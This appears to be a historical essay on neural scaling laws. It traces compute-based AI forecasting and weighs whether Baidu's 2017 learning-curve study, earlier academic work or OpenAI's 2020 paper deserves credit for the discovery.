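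They warned that no one could tell from past growth how long the trend would last. Within two months, Carey (2018) took up that problem in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. According to *On AI and Compute*, Carey thought an important milestone would be a training run that used as much computation as a human brain does in 18 years. At that point, a system with algorithms as good as the brain's might match an 18-year-old.

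Ajeya Cotra developed this kind of comparison at length in a 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated the compute needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy, using quantities such as the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, or the computation nervous systems performed over all of evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute.

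Some of these estimates start from a model of roughly brain-like size, so they need a rule for how much data such a model requires. For a model 1,000 times larger than an existing one, Baidu's word-model exponent implies about 22,000 times the data, OpenAI's overfitting rule about 170 times and Chinchilla's rule 1,000 times. The compute estimates from the first two differ by a factor of about 130. If compute doubles every ten months, that difference moves the forecast date by about six years.

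Cotra's documented link to this research is through OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues thank Cotra for discussions and feedback on drafts, so Cotra probably knew their results before publication. Hernandez is a second link. According to 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, he worked on forecasting methods at Open Philanthropy before joining OpenAI. Amodei also advised Open Philanthropy, but there is no good evidence that Baidu's results reached its forecasts through him.

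*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) directly cites the 2017 study, alongside OpenAI's paper and four other works, as evidence that capabilities depend on scale. The citation supports the paper's premise that compute is a reasonable proxy for progress, but its estimates use methods from *AI and compute* and don't use Baidu's exponents.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* covers 123 systems and finds slower growth than the 3.4-month doubling time reported by Amodei and Hernandez. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. For the very largest models, which the paper treats as a separate group from late 2015, it doubled about every ten months. The paper attributes the 3.4-month figure to a small sample and to fitting a single trend to two groups. It also reports that *AI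 and Compute*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, judged the 3.4-month pace unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties.

Even the slower growth outpaced some expectations. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their scaling laws must break down at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, because their recipe added data too slowly to prevent overfitting. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but the largest runs in the 2022 dataset had already used 8 × 10^23 operations.

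Jaime Sevilla now directs Epoch AI, a research organisation whose database covers more than 3,700 models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6 times. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures measure inputs and do not rely on learning curves.

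### From compute to abilities

Forecasting from compute is also much older than the Baidu lab. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that a shortage of computing power was holding AI back, and he compared computers with nervous systems to judge the size of the gap. OpenAI pointed readers to one of Moravec's articles when it extended its own analysis back to 1959. Baidu and OpenAI built on this older idea that hardware sets the pace by measuring how performance responds to more data, larger models and, in OpenAI's case, more compute, where Moravec had to rely on an analogy.

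But they mostly measured loss or error on a fixed test, and a forecast of loss does not predict when a particular ability will appear. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Hernandez largely accepts this. He told Clearer Thinking that the inputs to AI are predictable but "not exact capabilities", and that scores on single benchmarks are much harder to extrapolate than loss or a broad average.

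His example was speech recognition, which improved steadily for years but became widely useful only at about 95% accuracy, around the time of Amazon's Alexa. Baidu's learning curve could have helped estimate how much data it would take to reach 95%, but it could not have shown that people would start using the product at that level.

Forecasters have tried to narrow this gap. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots benchmark scores against loss for models of increasing size, up to GPT-3. Most categories of task improved at similar and fairly steady rates, though arithmetic and unscrambling words were exceptions. Loss therefore predicts average ability better than it predicts any one skill.

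Hernandez tracks "effective compute", which combines spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, by a factor of 44 by 2019. Hernandez multiplies this by roughly 40,000 for spending and eight for hardware to get an increase of about 14 million times in effective compute. To judge what the next increase might bring, he looks at an earlier one of similar size, such as the 300- to 600-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. From this he can get a sense of how impressive the next model will be, but not of which tasks it will master.

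In 2026, forecasters also follow task horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they would take a person. A talk published by AI Engineer covers them alongside compute growth and physical limits on scaling. A trend in task horizons is closer to a forecast of abilities than a trend in loss, but extending it still requires assuming it will last. In an Epoch AI discussion of AI in 2040, which begins with whether compute will keep growing fivefold, one speaker concedes that by then "my forecasting fails".

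## How participants and historians divide the credit

Whether Baidu discovered scaling laws depends on what counts as the discovery. Others had already noticed that bigger models and more data help, and had measured a power law. Baidu's researchers have a good claim to being the first to show that such laws hold across tasks. OpenAI was the first company to stake its future on them.

The participants don't disagree much about who deserves credit. OpenAI's 2020 paper cites Baidu's study as the closest prior work, and Amodei calls his own observations at Baidu informal. Most of the disagreement comes from journalists and commentators, who often don't specify which kind of "first" they mean.

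### Noticing that scale helps

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill, researchers at Microsoft, trained several kinds of program on the small problem of choosing between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, and the programs were still improving at that size. Some that did badly with little text overtook the ones that had done best with it. Banko and Brill suggested that the field should reconsider spending its money on algorithms instead of text.

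Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, who went on to run Baidu's lab, had reached a similar view about model size before the lab existed. In the newsletter piece *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng (2024) recalls that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, advised him to work on new algorithms and not to bet on scaling. A chart that Coates and Honglak Lee made in Ng's Stanford group convinced him otherwise. It plotted the accuracy of several simple models against the number of features they could learn, and the larger versions did better in every case. Ng presented the chart at a meeting in 2010 and calls it the main reason he started Google Brain.

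Ng is describing his own foresight, but the chart predates the lab by several years. It also adds context to Amodei's story. Amodei worked out the pattern himself, but in a lab whose leaders already believed in scale and had bought the GPUs to pursue it.

### Measuring a power law

Theorists predicted power laws decades before anyone had enough data to test them properly. In 1992 Shun-ichi Amari and two colleagues in Japan used methods from statistical physics to predict how a learning machine's error should fall as it sees more examples. They got exponents of −0.5, −1 or −2, depending on factors such as whether the examples contain mistakes. With these exponents, doubling the data would cut the error by 29%, 50% or 75%. Baidu measured cuts of 4.5% to 19%, so the theorists had predicted the right kind of curve but greatly overestimated how fast the error would fall.

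*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) explains why error can fall so slowly as data grows. Hutter, a researcher at DeepMind, points out that any reasonable model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data gives an exponent of −0.5 or −1, because it is only refining its estimates of those parameters. Slower curves require data that always contains something new to learn. Hutter's toy example is a learner that memorises every item it meets and so makes mistakes only on items it hasn't seen. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−(1+α), a pattern known as Zipf's law, the learner's error falls with an exponent of −α/(1+α). If α is 1, the exponent is −0.5. If α is 0.07, which means a very long tail of rare items, the exponent is −0.065, almost exactly what Baidu found for word models. That value of α was chosen to fit, and real networks do more than memorise,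 but the example shows how slow power laws could arise.

The practical use of learning curves is nearly as old as the theory. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a large database, so they trained each candidate on small samples, fitted a power law plus a constant to its errors, and predicted how it would do on the full set. They tested the method on neural networks. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu recommended much the same procedure 24 years later. They didn't mention the Bell Labs paper in their review of earlier work, but they did discuss Banko and Brill's work at Microsoft, whose results they read as a power law. They also estimated that two of Banko and Brill's programs grew in size as the data to the power 0.72, close to the 0.69 they measured for their own word models.

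Baidu was not the first to fit a power law to a neural network's errors, whether one counts Deep Speech 2 in 2015 or its 2017 study. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) lists three other groups that reported between 2015 and 2018 that error follows a power law in the amount of data.

Google came close to the same result in July 2017, five months before the Baidu study. Chen Sun and colleagues trained image networks on up to 300 million pictures and found that performance kept rising, but they described the gain as logarithmic. Under a logarithmic rule, each doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points to performance, whereas under a power law it removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Hestness and colleagues called Google's conclusion curious, but the two rules are hard to tell apart over a limited range.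 The table compares them for an invented task that starts at 40% error. The power law has an exponent of −0.1, and the logarithmic rule is set to agree with it at 1 and 30 times the starting amount of data.

| Data | Error under a power law (%) | Error under a logarithmic rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 3× | 35.8 | 36.3 |
| 10× | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| 30× | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 1,000× | 20.0 | 16.6 |
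| 30,000× | 14.3 | 5.0 |

Over a thirtyfold range of data, the two rules' predictions never differ by more than about half a point, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. At 30,000 times the data, Baidu's formula predicts almost three times as many errors as Google's logarithmic rule, which predicts a negative number of errors once the data grows a little further. Google's rule described its team's results well, but Baidu's formula was better for extrapolating, which is what later forecasters needed.

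### Showing that it holds across tasks

Hestness and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to measure how both error and model size scale across a broad range of applications and models. No earlier study was nearly as broad. The Bell Labs and Microsoft papers, Deep Speech 2 and Google's image study each dealt with one kind of problem.

Researchers working on the same question credited Baidu fairly quickly. Rosenfeld and colleagues called the Baidu study the most relevant earlier work and its power laws "strikingly consistent". In his introduction, Hutter names Baidu and OpenAI as the groups that had most notably quantified "bigger is better", although his abstract mentions only OpenAI.

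Rosenfeld and colleagues also complicate OpenAI's share of the credit. In its simplest form, their formula for error was

error = a × (data)^−α + b × (model size)^−β + c

where c is the irreducible error and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. This put data and model size into one equation, as OpenAI's paper did a few months later. They fitted a version of it, with an extra term for models too small or too poorly trained to beat guessing, to six image datasets and three text datasets. To test it, they used models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the examples, then predicted the error of the large ones. On the main image and text datasets, the predictions were off by less than 5% on average. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, leaving aside those that represent individual words, so this was a long way from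 GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues say that they had finished their own work when the Rosenfeld paper appeared, which makes it a case of two groups arriving at nearly the same time. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later used an equation of the same shape as the one above.

OpenAI's original contribution was mainly its treatment of compute, which covered how loss falls as the compute budget grows and how to divide that budget between model size and data. Two years later, DeepMind revised the advice on dividing the budget. Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, has since blamed the original advice on a bug, according to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. Even if Almeida is right, the error concerns the best split, not the finding by many groups that loss falls predictably.

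Rediscovery seems to be common in this field. Hutter notes that approximation theorists had shown by the 1990s that error can fall as a power of model size. He adds that Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's scaling study, and a co-author confirmed this by experiment in a 2020 paper without knowing about the earlier theory.

### Betting a company on it

Google had most of what it needed to scale up language models first. Ng writes that he planned for Google Brain to use the company's enormous computing capacity to scale up deep learning. Google then designed its own AI chips and invented the transformer. In January 2017 its researchers described a language model with 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3's 175 billion, though only a small part of the network was active for any given word. But Google did not go on to concentrate its resources on one ever-larger language model.

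DeepMind also used a great deal of computation, but on games. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, compares the amounts. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations a second for a day. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017, the year of Baidu's scaling study, took an estimated 1,860, about half as much. Baidu's earlier Deep Speech 2 took about a quarter of one petaflop/s-day. However, AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing against itself, and the result did not show whether more text would keep improving a language model.

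OpenAI's contribution was to choose language and keep scaling. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (TIME, 2024) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has partly credited the company's success to a "religious level of belief" in scaling, at a time when others thought the idea heretical. Altman has an interest in this account, but Branwen's essay supports the claim that the bet was unusual. Branwen thought GPT-3 had vindicated scaling and wanted people to take it seriously, but still considered it unlikely that many organisations would change course, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". That forecast was wrong within a few years.

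Baidu was willing to make this kind of bet early on. In 2012 it tried to buy the small company that Geoffrey Hinton, the most prominent researcher in neural networks, had set up with Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky. 成 reports that Baidu was prepared to pay $12 million. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid, and the price reached $44 million before Hinton chose Google. He said a back injury made regular travel to China difficult. If Baidu had won, Sutskever might have been working there when Amodei arrived. But by the time the scaling study was ready, Ng and Coates had left, and no one at the lab was in a position to use the results to ask for a GPT-sized budget.

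### Why the 2017 study drew less notice

Cost probably explains some of the difference. Baidu's experiments took fifty years of GPU time, or about 438,000 hours. At $3 an hour, roughly what a cloud provider charged for a top GPU in late 2017, that would have cost about $1.3 million, too much for most university groups to check or extend the work. Where the papers appeared doesn't explain the difference, since both Baidu's study and OpenAI's circulated as preprints.

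Rosenfeld and colleagues raised a related objection in 2019. The Baidu study showed that a power law existed for the best model at each dataset size, but it gave no way to predict the error of a particular model. Finding the best model meant testing many designs at full scale, at what they called "prohibitive computational costs". A team that had finished this search had already done most of the work the curve was supposed to save. Rosenfeld and colleagues' own method set the rule for enlarging the model in advance, so it needed no search. OpenAI's paper was similarly convenient because a reader could use it to calculate a model size from a compute budget.

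The study also went against what most people in the field were working on. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) says that before the 2020s most AI researchers looked for progress in new architectures. Baidu's finding that a new design shifts the curve without making it steeper was unwelcome to them. Its language results also looked discouraging, because almost no one could collect thousands of times more text. The recurrent networks it used soon fell out of use in language work.

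But GPT-3 probably mattered more than any of this. OpenAI released it four months after its scaling paper, and the model's loss continued along the line the paper had predicted. Baidu never released a model that extended its own 2017 curves in this way. Even GPT-3 took a while to make an impression. Branwen complained in 2020 that it had met with "remarkably little interest from researchers". OpenAI's paper became famous along with the products built on it, and by then few people had any reason to look up a study of recurrent networks from a lab that had lost its leaders.

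### How later accounts assign the credit

Professional historians seem to have written little about the lab. Most judgments about who deserves credit come from people who worked at the companies or from journalists writing about other subjects.

Ng's account is the best known. In the 2024 letter he says that his team at Baidu showed that performance improves in a straight line on logarithmic axes as a model grows, and calls this "a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws". "Precursor" seems about right, but the study mainly plotted error against the amount of data, with model size adjusted to suit, and it came out nearly nine months after Ng resigned. He hired the team and set its direction, so he has some claim to the work, but his account runs through Google Brain and the Baidu lab, both of which he founded, so it is also a history of his own career.

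TIME, which has no such stake, gives Baidu more credit. It says the company's researchers showed in 2017 that more data and computing power bring predictable improvements in images, speech and language, and that OpenAI noticed the same trend in 2020 and coined the term "scaling laws". TIME has the order right but overstates what Baidu measured, since the study has no curve for computing power. OpenAI made the term famous, but physicists studying neural networks had already used it in a 1993 paper, "Scaling laws in learning of classification tasks".

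In early 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that people online were again debating whether Baidu discovered scaling laws before OpenAI. A reworded copy of the report survives as Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*. It frames the debate partly as one between countries, with some people arguing that China explored these ideas before the United States, and cites Amodei's memory of speech recognition in 2014 as evidence. The national framing doesn't fit the facts very well. A Chinese company paid for the work, but an American-led lab did it in California, and many of its researchers went on to American companies. Amodei's informal recollection is also weak support for a claim about who was first.

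Technical writers still differ on where to begin the history of scaling laws. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, has a section on early work on predicting loss before she turns to OpenAI, where she used to work. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026) opens with OpenAI's report of early 2020. Starting there is reasonable in an article about large language models, but readers who know the subject only from such articles will assume that OpenAI discovered scaling laws.

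Chinese retrospectives have tended to credit Baidu through Amodei's work there. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.8 trillion. The next morning Huxiu carried *百度最狠前员工* ("Baidu's most ruthless former employee"), by the investment news service PEdaily. According to the article, Deep Speech 2's accuracy rose along a smooth, stable curve as its model, data and computing power grew together, and this was an early form of the scaling laws. The article then turns to OpenAI's 2020 paper, calling Amodei a core author, and does not mention the 2017 study.

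The article credits Amodei with smooth curves that Hestness and colleagues measured two years after he had left. A story linking a Chinese employer to a trillion-dollar listing clearly suited an investment publication better. The article does mention that Amodei's name comes first on the Deep Speech 2 paper because its 34 authors are listed alphabetically, which should make readers cautious.

Leiphone's account, published four months before the listing, covers the contest over speech recognition inside Baidu and doesn't discuss scaling laws. The Beijing engineers, led by Jia Lei, narrowly won an internal test against the Californian lab. Ng reportedly complained to senior management about their data, and Baidu then put Jia's team under Ng, after which Jia left. Years later, a senior member of Jia's team told Leiphone that Ng's group had been far ahead of its time in building speech recognition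 as a single end-to-end network.
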